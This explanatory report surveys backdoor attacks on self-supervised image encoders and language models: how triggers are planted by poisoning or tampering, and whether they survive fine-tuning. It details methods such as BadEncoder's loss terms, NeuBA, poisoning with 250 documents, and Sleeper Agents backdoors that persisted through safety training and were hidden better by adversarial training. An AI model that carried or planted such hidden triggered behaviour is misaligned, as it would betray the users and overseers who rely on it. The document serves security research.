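# Backdoors in self-supervised encoders beyond language: what is known about their transfer to downstream tasks, and what has not been tested

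## Self-supervised encoders, backdoors and what counts as transfer

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a graph, into a list of numbers (a vector) that other models can use. Inputs with similar content should get similar vectors. For example, the vectors for two photographs of dogs should be closer to each other than either is to the vector for a photograph of a lorry. A developer who has a good encoder and wants to recognise traffic signs can often train a small model on its vectors instead of training a large network from scratch.

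*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes how image encoders are usually built and used. A company with large resources, such as Google, Facebook or OpenAI, trains an encoder on a huge unlabelled dataset and shares it. This stage is called pre-training and accounts for most of the expense. Customers then adapt the encoder to their own classification jobs, called downstream tasks, with few labelled examples or none. This arrangement is vulnerable because one encoder may end up inside many systems. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The backdoor transfers if it still works in a system that someone else has built on the encoder with clean data.

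### How an encoder learns without labels

Self-supervised learning derives its training task from the data itself, without human labels. Contrastive learning is one large family of these methods, and its best-known example for images is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses SimCLR as the reference point for later algorithms.

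SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives $2N$ copies. The encoder $f$ turns copy $\tilde{x}_i$ into a vector $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$. A small extra network $g$, the projection head, turns that into a second vector $z_i = g(h_i)$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

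$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\lVert u\rVert \lVert v\rVert)$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ equals 1 except when $k = i$, so the sum leaves out the comparison of a copy with itself. The temperature $\tau$ is positive and sets how sharply the loss separates more similar copies from less similar ones. The fraction is therefore the true partner's share of the total weight of all the other copies in the batch. When the partner is much more similar to the copy than the others are, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. With the default batch of 4,096 images, the loss compares each pair with 8,190 copies of other images.

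After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and keep $f$. They report that different crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours, and that colour histograms alone were enough to tell images apart. A network could therefore solve the matching task without learning anything about objects, so they distort the colours. Any feature that helps match two copies of the same image lowers the loss, and a small patch that an attacker has added to many images could in principle be such a feature.

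Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to images and their captions in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained the image encoder and text encoder of their system, CLIP, together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N \times N$ combinations of an image and a caption. Training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true combinations and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which give more than a billion combinations. Whether CLIP is self-supervised depends partly on how the term is used. Radford and colleagues note that earlier researchers had described such methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. This report follows Jia and colleagues, who count CLIP as self-supervised because nobody labels the images for the purpose.

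Masked modelling instead trains an encoder by hiding part of the input and predicting it. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches and hide 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small second network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. After pre-training, the decoder is discarded and the encoder receives whole images. The idea follows BERT, a language model that learned by predicting hidden words, though BERT typically hides only 15% of its input. He and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, since a missing patch of sky is much easier to guess from its neighbours than a missing word. Because this training never compares one image with another, it lacks the matching step that an attacker can exploit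 in SimCLR or CLIP.

### Three ways of using an encoder

Leaving the encoder frozen takes the least computation, and its weights stay exactly as the user downloaded them. The user runs labelled images through the encoder, collects the vectors and trains a small classifier on them. When the classifier is linear, researchers call this linear evaluation or linear probing, and it is also the standard way to measure how good an encoder is.

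An encoder that comes with a matching text encoder allows zero-shot use, which needs no labelled examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and the text encoder turns the sentences into vectors. The system then assigns each image to the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's vector. CLIP classified 76.2% of the test images correctly this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples. Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier, so zero-shot use is mathematically close to the frozen case, and the image encoder again stays unchanged. On most datasets, zero-shot accuracy was still 10 to 25 points below that of a classifier trained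 on the same image vectors with all the labels, which gives users a reason to collect labels where they can.

In full fine-tuning, the user continues to train all the encoder's weights, together with a new output layer, on the downstream task. An intermediate option is to retrain only the last few layers. How much fine-tuning changes the result depends heavily on the task, as a selection from the twelve datasets of Chen and colleagues shows. All figures are accuracies in per cent for the same large network.

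| Dataset | Linear classifier on the frozen SimCLR encoder | SimCLR encoder, fully fine-tuned | Same network trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 60.0 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Aircraft | 61.2 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
| Pets | 89.2 | 92.1 | 82.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 72.5 |

On Cars, fine-tuning adds 32 points, but a network that starts from random weights does almost as well, so nearly all the accuracy comes from the labelled data. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, fine-tuning adds almost nothing and the pre-trained weights are essential. Masked autoencoders also gain from fine-tuning. With a large model, He and colleagues measured 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier and 84.9% after fine-tuning. They attribute the gain to the last layers, which specialise in reconstructing pixels and which fine-tuning can adapt to recognition.

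These figures measure ordinary accuracy without a backdoor, but they still give a reason for caution. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a backdoor, and how much those weights need to change varies by task. A backdoor that works on a frozen encoder therefore does not show that it will also work after fine-tuning.

### Backdoors, triggers and how to count a success

The standard definitions come from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a backdoored network as one that performs well on ordinary inputs, including the user's held-out validation data, but misbehaves on inputs with a secret property the attacker chose. In the paper's example, a classifier for American street signs mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a special sticker, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. This is a targeted backdoor because it forces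 an output the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted backdoor only makes the output wrong.

In an early test of transfer, Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to recognise Swedish ones. The new classifier's accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present. The original network had learned from labels, so the result does not show whether backdoors in self-supervised encoders transfer. Only the weaker effect survived retraining, as the trigger caused more errors but did not produce a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

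Researchers usually report two numbers for a targeted backdoor. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the formulas. Let $f$ now be the finished classifier, $x$ a test input with true class $y$, $T(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ the attacker's target class. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t].$$

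A careful attacker wants the second number to be high and the first to be no lower than with a clean encoder, since a loss of accuracy might deter users.

The attack success rate overstates a backdoor's effect when the test set includes images of the target class. With ten equally common classes and a trigger that does nothing, a good classifier will still correctly assign about 10% of the triggered images to the target. The flip rate is stricter because it counts only inputs of another class whose prediction the trigger changes to the target. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), a paper on language models, uses a slightly looser version, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target. A model without a backdoor still scored 4.2% on this measure, presumably through ordinary mistakes, so a success rate needs a baseline. *GhostEncoder*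 (2023) provides one by applying the same triggers to a classifier built on a clean encoder.

The baseline also helps to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", and encoders have them too. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) presents a method that alters images until their vectors resemble that of a chosen image, so that classifiers built on the encoder tend to give both the same class. The attack worked against encoders from ten self-supervised methods, on three datasets, without access to the downstream task. To the owner of such a classifier, this would look much like a backdoor that had transferred. To tell the two apart, one can run the altered image through a clean encoder of the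 same kind. If the attack works there too, a backdoor is not needed to explain it.

### Two routes into an encoder

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data or through the weights, which require very different kinds of access. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker doesn't touch the training code or the weights. The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate. With labelled data, the simplest method is to add the trigger to some images and give them the target label. Without labels, the attacker has to associate the trigger with the target through the images alone or, with CLIP, through the captions. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoored inputs, assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training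 except that it is self-supervised.

In model tampering, which NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker decides what weights the user receives. NIST mentions suppliers of model technology as one source of the danger. *DEFUSE* describes the strongest version, in which the attacker fully controls the data, the architecture and the training process. Jia and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed with less control. Besides a dishonest provider, they consider a third party who alters a clean encoder and publishes the result, for example on GitHub. This attacker needs unlabelled images and at least one image of the target class, but not the original pre-training data.

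Tampering is more powerful than poisoning because the attacker can adjust the weights directly and test the result before release, whereas a poisoner relies on somebody else's training run to produce the backdoor. High success rates for tampered encoders are therefore weak evidence about poisoned ones. But tampering works only on users who get their encoder from an untrusted source, a limit that Jia and colleagues state and that also applies to *DSBA* (2026), a later attack on image encoders. Poisoned data can reach an honest provider, and users then get the backdoor even if they download the genuine file directly from that provider.

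### What transfer depends on

A backdoored classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label directly, but an encoder outputs only a vector, which a model the attacker has never seen turns into a decision. For a targeted backdoor to transfer, the encoder must map an input with the trigger near where it maps, say, stop signs, and the user's classifier must have learned from clean data to label vectors there "stop sign". If the user is sorting flowers, there is no such class, and the trigger may cause errors but not the one the attacker wanted. If fine-tuning has moved the vectors of triggered inputs elsewhere, the targeted backdoor also fails to transfer.

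The attacker's knowledge therefore matters. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the downstream task and target class in advance but cannot access the user's data or influence the user's training. *FIDA* (2026), an attack on face encoders, assumes that the attacker knows neither the downstream tasks nor the models and data that users will employ, and requires the backdoor to survive ordinary transfer learning. Even this attacker has a few reference images that show a target attribute, and so makes some guess about what users will want to recognise, which only an untargeted backdoor avoids.

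To assess a claim that a backdoor transfers, we need to know who planted it and how, what they knew about the downstream task, and how much the user changed the encoder before anyone tested the trigger. The attack is easiest when the attacker tampers with the encoder directly and knows the target class in advance, and the user leaves the encoder frozen. It is hardest when the attacker can only poison a few examples in someone else's training data and doesn't know the downstream task, and the user fine-tunes the whole encoder.

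## What language models showed about backdoors that outlast adaptation

Language models are the standard of comparison because researchers tested them early in the harder case of full fine-tuning on clean data. The earlier experiments used BERT, a self-supervised encoder that splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. The user's classifier usually takes a single vector for the whole text as input. Later experiments used generative models, which write text, and tested whether a backdoor survives the training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

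### Backdoors in BERT

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig tampered with BERT in the role of an attacker who knows the downstream task and has either the user's dataset or a similar public one. Their triggers were rare letter groups such as "cf". They also set out why fine-tuning threatens a backdoor at all. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $L_P$ a loss that is low when triggered texts go to the target class, $L_{FT}$ the loss that the user reduces in fine-tuning, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One step of fine-tuning changes the attacker's loss by approximately

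$$L_P\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big) - L_P(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_P(\theta)^\top \nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their inner product is negative, so the fine-tuning step raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, to a first approximation. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalized negative inner products when they trained the tampered weights. They also initialized each trigger's vector to the average vector of words typical of the target class.

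Kurita and colleagues then retrained all of BERT's weights for three passes over clean data, as a user would. In sentiment classification, the triggers turned 100% of the negative sentences positive, even when the attacker had only reviews from another source. In toxicity detection, the rate was between 97% and 100%. The attack worked less well on spam, although each email contained 30 trigger words. An attacker with the user's own dataset got 58% of the spam through. An attacker with a different spam dataset got 61% through, but the model's score on clean email fell from 99 to 69, which any user would notice. They suspect that spam's own signals are too strong for a few added words to outweigh.

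This attacker still had to know the task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues removed that requirement in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) with the neuron-level backdoor attack, or NeuBA. They continued BERT's ordinary pre-training with an added objective that ties each of six triggers to its own fixed output vector. If $t$ is a trigger and $v_t$ its vector, the tampered encoder gives $f(x \text{ with } t) = v_t$ for every text $x$. Any classifier $g$ the user later puts on top assigns $v_t$ to a single class, so every text containing $t$ gets that class.

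The attacker cannot predict which class each trigger will produce, because that depends partly on the random starting weights of the user's classifier. But once the system is running, the attacker can submit each trigger separately and see which class it returns. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues chose vectors that are far apart so that at least one trigger would probably produce the class the attacker wants.

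Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, reached a similar design with less computation. They made two copies of a finished BERT and froze one as a reference. They trained the other to match the reference on clean text and to output a fixed vector for the whole text when a trigger was present. They spread the fixed vectors evenly across corners of the output space to cover as many classes as possible. Eight triggers reached an average of 95% of the classes in a four-class news task, but only 68% in a nine-class task. Sixteen triggers reached 82% in the nine-class task. An attacker who doesn't know the task is therefore less certain to reach a chosen class as the number of classes grows.

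Shen and colleagues presumably retrained all the parameters in their tests, since they describe this as the usual practice in language processing and criticise earlier image attacks for retraining only the last layers. They mostly measure how many times a trigger must appear in a text before the prediction changes. After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, rare-word triggers had to appear an average of 2.4 times in product reviews and 1.9 times in tweets. The method also worked on a task that labels every word. A fine-tuned model that had recognised 98% of the names in a text recognised almost none once a trigger was present.

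Shen and colleagues also tested the published NeuBA model, for which Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had reported success rates above 90%. When placed at the start of the text, its six triggers succeeded 31% of the time on average, compared with 78% for Shen and colleagues' own method. Part of the gap between the 31% and the rates reported earlier probably comes from how success was counted, since Zhang's group took the best trigger for each class and Shen's group averaged over all six. In the second test, one of the six still worked 98.7% of the time, while the weakest worked 6.5% of the time. Any particular trigger may not survive, but an attacker who can try several may well find one that has.

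### The same attack on text and on images

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also applied NeuBA to image networks, which allows a rare matched comparison between language and image models. The image triggers were six small chessboard patches in the bottom right corner. For both kinds of model, they fine-tuned all the weights on two-class tasks and repeated this from five random starting points. The table gives the mean attack success rate for each class, in per cent. The rate is calculated only on inputs from outside the target class, so the figures are comparable with those of Kurita and colleagues.

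| Network | Results by task |
|---|---|
| BERT (text) | Sentiment 100.0 and 93.0; toxicity 99.9 and 91.9; spam 99.2 and 92.5 |
| RoBERTa (text) | Sentiment 96.7 and 99.7; toxicity 100.0 and 100.0; spam 100.0 and 100.0 |
| VGGNet (images) | Types of waste, cats and dogs, traffic signs: 100.0 for every class |
| ViT (images) | Types of waste, cats and dogs, traffic signs: 100.0 for every class |
| VGGNet with batch normalisation (images) | Waste 100.0 for one class only; cats 53.7, dogs 80.0; signs 100.0 for one class only |

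On clean inputs, the backdoored versions of the first four networks scored within half a point of the clean versions. The backdoor was also more consistent in the image networks than in BERT. BERT's rate for the weaker class in each task varied by about 14 to 16 points between starting points, while the rates for VGGNet and ViT did not vary.

The image networks seem to have learned from labelled pictures, so this result may not show that self-supervised image encoders are at least as vulnerable as language encoders. The paper gives image classification as its example of pre-training for images, and the networks were trained on ImageNet with labels. The traffic-sign task was also easy, with only two kinds of sign.

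The last row of the table, on batch normalisation, is particularly relevant to image encoders. This common component rescales the values inside a network according to the statistics of its data. With batch normalisation, all six triggers led to the same class in two of the three tasks, so the attacker could no longer choose the target. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues saw the same in ResNet, which many image encoders use. They suspect that the backdoor was stored in the normalisation parameters and became distorted when the user's images differed from the pre-training images.

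### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

The usual explanation for why these backdoors survive fine-tuning is that their triggers are rare. Each token has its own input vector, called an embedding, which fine-tuning adjusts only if the token affects the loss. A token that never occurs in the user's data does not affect the loss, so its embedding stays practically as the attacker left it. Fine-tuning does change the deeper layers, but usually only a little, and the clean data contain no example that contradicts the link between the trigger and its fixed output vector. Kurita and colleagues chose rare triggers because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite a common one.

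Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by sorting triggers into four levels, from tokens that occur in the fine-tuning data to tokens whose embeddings are very unlike anything in it. Triggers that occur in the fine-tuning data did much worse than the others, succeeding less than 20% of the time in the spam task. The success rate rose and varied less as the triggers became less similar to the data.

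Shen and colleagues' results with ordinary words as triggers do not fit this explanation. "The" occurred 40,124 times in the fine-tuning reviews, yet it still took only 1.7 insertions to change a prediction, while "useful" occurred 128 times and took 3.5. Fine-tuning most damaged triggers that matter for judging a review, such as "great", which took 8.4 insertions, and "bad", which took 14.8.

They also swapped parts between a clean BERT and a backdoored one. The backdoored deeper layers produced the attacker's vector even with clean embeddings, but backdoored embeddings with clean deeper layers did not. In this attack, the backdoor lies in layers that every text passes through and that fine-tuning updates, so an embedding left unchanged by fine-tuning cannot explain why the backdoor survives.

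A broader explanation fits both sets of results better. Clean fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place when learning the user's task does not require changing the network's response to the trigger, which in the equation above means that the product of the two gradients is close to zero. A trigger can meet this condition because it never occurs in the fine-tuning data or because it is irrelevant to the task. If this is right, a backdoor can survive without a vocabulary of separate tokens, including in image models, where the same weights process the trigger patch and the rest of the picture. The results for VGGNet and ViT agree with this. However, the explanation is an interpretation of a handful of experiments, none of which measured the gradients during a user's fine-tuning.

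### From text classifiers to chatbots

A generative model goes through more adaptation than a classifier. After pre-training the model, developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations and then train it on human judgements about which answers are better. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied this kind of safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

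Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear who could do this in practice. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows how durable a backdoor can be once planted, but provides little evidence about whether an outsider could plant one by posting text on the web.

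To test that, Zhang, Rando and colleagues pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the data. The attacker wrote the poisoned documents as conversations but did not know the chat format the developer would use. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on conversations and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

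The researchers tested three backdoors. The first made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and after all the clean training it still worked on up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones on the same test. The second made the model repeat its confidential instructions. In models above one billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written extraction prompt did from clean models. The third, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive the clean training. A fourth attack, which needs no trigger and so is not a backdoor, gave the models a lasting bias toward certain products and false facts.

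Zhang, Rando and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after this training, which is a lenient standard for the weaker attacks. They also trained their models on only about 5% of the data used in a full training run of OLMo, the open model family whose training they copied. They gradually lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish backdoor, which had a very large effect, and found that it still persisted at 0.001%.

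Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, questioned whether the amount of poison an attacker needs should be measured as a percentage of the training data. Larger models usually train on more data, so an attacker who needs a fixed share would need more documents. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data, again to make the models produce gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but they observed no success with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the larger amount of clean text.

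The two studies agree only roughly on how much poisoned text is enough to implant a backdoor, because their poisoned documents differed in form. For Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about one million tokens, was enough, and a tenth of that was not clearly enough. For Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, were enough, and 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, were not.

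Souly and colleagues got the 250-document figure by testing models on plain text right after pre-training, before any chatbot training, so it only concerns planting a backdoor. Most of the evidence that such a backdoor lasts comes from the earlier experiment, whose largest model had 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless credits both studies with showing that backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training.

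### What is firm, and what depends on the conditions

It is well established that full fine-tuning on clean data does not by itself remove a backdoor from a language encoder. Three groups found this in tampered versions of BERT, and Shen and colleagues found it in five other encoders. In those five, a trigger had to appear in the input between one and about three times on average to work. Among generative models, the evidence is strongest for backdoors that make the model output gibberish, which two experiments planted through pre-training data alone. In other cases, how much of a backdoor remains depends on choices the attacker does not control.

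One of these is the learning rate. When Kurita and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005, still an ordinary value for BERT, the share of negative sentences that their triggers turned positive fell from 100% to 65%, and the model lost about two points of clean accuracy. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also saw a clear decline in BERT, but a smaller effect in VGGNet.

The amount of clean data also matters. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, most triggers kept working until the user had about 128,000 clean examples, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Repeating the same data had much less effect, as most triggers weakened somewhat at first and then stayed at the same level over 25 passes. Shen and colleagues note that most public classification datasets have fewer than 100,000 examples, so many users would never have enough data to remove the backdoor. However, the success rates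 above 90% for BERT come from datasets with at most about 67,000 training examples.

How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on which layers the user keeps. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reset the backdoored BERT's pooler, the small layer after its main layers, before fine-tuning, the success rates in the sentiment task fell from 100% and 93% to 58% and 7%. Resetting the last layer of VGGNet made almost no difference. They conclude that the backdoor is mainly near the output in BERT but not in VGGNet, so resetting the final layer, which partly protects users of a language encoder, may do nothing for users of an image network.

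For generative models, the main uncertainty is which backdoored behaviours persist. Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training did not remove their backdoors, while Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that it overwrote the one for harmful requests. The two experiments introduced the backdoor at different stages and used different amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also suggest that their models, after so little pre-training, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern. These models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the backdoor still had some effect, but not the one the attacker wanted. Souly and colleagues did plant a backdoor for harmful requests in a finished chatbot model of 8 billion parameters, but through its fine-tuning data, which leaves open whether one from pre-training would last. Gibberish is an easier behaviour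 to instil, so its persistence does not show that every other behaviour would persist.

A backdoor that works almost perfectly can still fade with further training. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. They compared only three mixtures and decline to draw a general rule from them.

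All these experiments on generative models measured what a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether poisoned pre-training data can plant a backdoor that survives all of an AI agent's training and makes the agent carry out an action in the environment where it works.

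## BadEncoder: a tampered image encoder used without retraining

BadEncoder is the reference case for image encoders. Jia, Liu and Gong presented it as the first backdoor attack on self-supervised learning. It works under the conditions that favour an attacker most, in which the attacker tampers with the encoder directly and knows the target class in advance, and the encoder stays frozen. Researchers still treat it as a standard test; for example, *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting triggered images, includes it among the attacks used to test its detector.

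### What the attacker has and what the attack optimises

The attacker needs a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images, which Jia and colleagues call the shadow dataset, and a few reference images for each target class, such as photographs of trucks from the internet. One reference image per class was enough in most of the experiments. The attacker has no access to the user's data or training.

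An older method, the latent backdoor attack, needs a large labelled dataset from the user's task. Jia and colleagues adapted it to encoders and gave it up to half of the test images from the other classes. It succeeded at most 24% of the time, compared with more than 98% for BadEncoder.

BadEncoder has two aims. Effectiveness means that the user's classifier assigns triggered images to the target class, and utility means that the encoder stays as good as before on clean images. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the tampered one, $r$ a reference image, $D$ the shadow dataset and $T(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger. With one target and one reference image, the attack combines three terms:

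$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(T(x)),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

It then adjusts the weights of $f'$ to minimise $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where both $\lambda$s are 1 by default. As in SimCLR, $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. For vectors scaled to length 1, the squared distance between $u$ and $v$ is $2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(u,v)$, so higher similarity means smaller distance.

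$L_0$ pulls the vectors of all triggered images towards the vector of the reference image. $L_1$ keeps the reference image's vector close to where the clean encoder put it, presumably near the vectors of other trucks. Both terms serve the effectiveness goal. $L_2$ serves the utility goal by keeping the vectors of ordinary images in place.

Jia and colleagues removed one loss term at a time in a test on ten classes of everyday objects, with "truck" as the target. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with all three terms, 59% without $L_1$, and 9% without $L_0$, which is about the rate a harmless trigger would produce with ten classes. Removing $L_2$ lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also lowered the success rate to 9%, because the damaged classifier no longer recognised the reference image as a truck. The attacker therefore has reason to preserve the encoder's quality both to avoid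 suspicion and to make the attack work.

### Why a classifier on a frozen encoder inherits the backdoor

Suppose that an encoder outputs only two numbers for each image. A typical photograph of a bird gets the vector (0.20, 0.98), and the attacker's reference photograph of a truck gets (0.96, 0.28). With the clean encoder, a white square in the corner of the bird photograph hardly changes its vector. With the tampered encoder, the square moves the bird to (0.94, 0.34), right beside the truck. The user now trains a classifier on clean images only. It might learn any of these rules:

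| Rule for "truck" | Reference truck (0.96, 0.28) | Bird with trigger (0.94, 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| First number larger than the second | Truck | Truck |
| Second number below 0.2 | Not a truck | Not a truck |
| Second number below 0.3 | Truck | Not a truck |

The classifier receives only the vectors, so no rule could separate the two images if their vectors were identical. If the vectors are close but not identical, the triggered bird gets the same label as the reference truck as long as the truck is farther from the classifier's boundary than from the triggered bird. Here the two vectors are 0.06 apart. Under the first rule, the truck is 0.48 from the boundary, so the backdoor works. The second rule misclassifies the truck and gives the triggered bird the same label. Under the third rule, the boundary runs between the two vectors, so the backdoor fails. This is possible, but nothing in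 the clean data would push a boundary into such a narrow gap.

Measurements on real encoders broadly confirm this. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, compared the vectors that encoders produced for 1,024 random photographs. In a tampered encoder, the average similarity between the vectors was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it, so the trigger made them nearly identical. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

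The example is misleading in one respect, because BadEncoder's triggered vectors form a tight cluster far outside the region that clean images occupy, as Tao, Wang and colleagues found in *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*. By their measure, the triggered set was more than 14 times as far from a clean set as two random clean sets were from each other. A few components of the triggered vectors were also unusually large. A likely reason is that cosine similarity ignores length, so the attack controls the direction of the triggered vectors but not their size. This makes no difference for zero-shot use, because CLIP compares only directions. For a trained classifier, the geometry makes it likely but not certain that the classifier will inherit the backdoor, so this has to be tested by experiment.

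The attacker only needs the vectors of triggered images to fall where the user's classifier assigns the target class, so they don't have to form a tight cluster. Tao and colleagues built a variant, DRUPE, that spreads these vectors across the region of the target class. The vectors' average similarity was only 0.39, yet the attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time on average over nine combinations of encoder and task.

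### The results

Jia and colleagues first trained their own encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR10 or STL10, which both contain small photographs of everyday objects in ten classes. The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image, about a tenth of its area. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on top of the frozen encoder, using clean labelled images from another dataset. The downstream tasks were CIFAR10, STL10, GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) and SVHN (digits from house numbers).

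BadEncoder then attacked two public encoders, CLIP's image encoder and one that Google had trained on ImageNet. All figures in the table are percentages. The baseline is the same trigger's success rate with the clean encoder.

| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy, clean → tampered encoder | Baseline | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 81.8 → 82.3 | 2.8 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 58.5 → 69.3 | 37.5 | 99.1 |
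| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 76.1 → 76.2 | 10.4 | 99.7 |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 76.1 → 76.6 | 1.7 | 95.0 |
| STL10 | SVHN | 55.4 → 65.6 | 46.1 | 97.6 |
| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 86.8 → 86.6 | 12.3 | 98.5 |
| Google, ImageNet | GTSRB | 76.5 → 78.4 | 5.5 | 98.9 |
| Google, ImageNet | STL10 | 95.7 → 95.7 | 10.2 | 100.0 |
| Google, ImageNet | SVHN | 72.6 → 73.8 | 32.3 | 99.9 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | GTSRB | 82.4 → 82.1 | 5.4 | 99.3 |
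| CLIP, trained classifier | STL10 | 97.1 → 96.7 | 10.0 | 99.8 |
| CLIP, trained classifier | SVHN | 70.6 → 70.3 | 20.8 | 100.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 29.8 → 29.8 | 2.0 | 99.8 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 94.6 → 92.8 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 11.7 → 11.2 | 53.6 | 100.0 |

The attack succeeded at least 95% of the time in every case, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 1.8 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, tampering with the encoders that the researchers had trained themselves raised accuracy by about ten points, so a user comparing the clean and tampered versions would have picked the tampered one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training for the backdoor improved the encoder's features for this noisy dataset.

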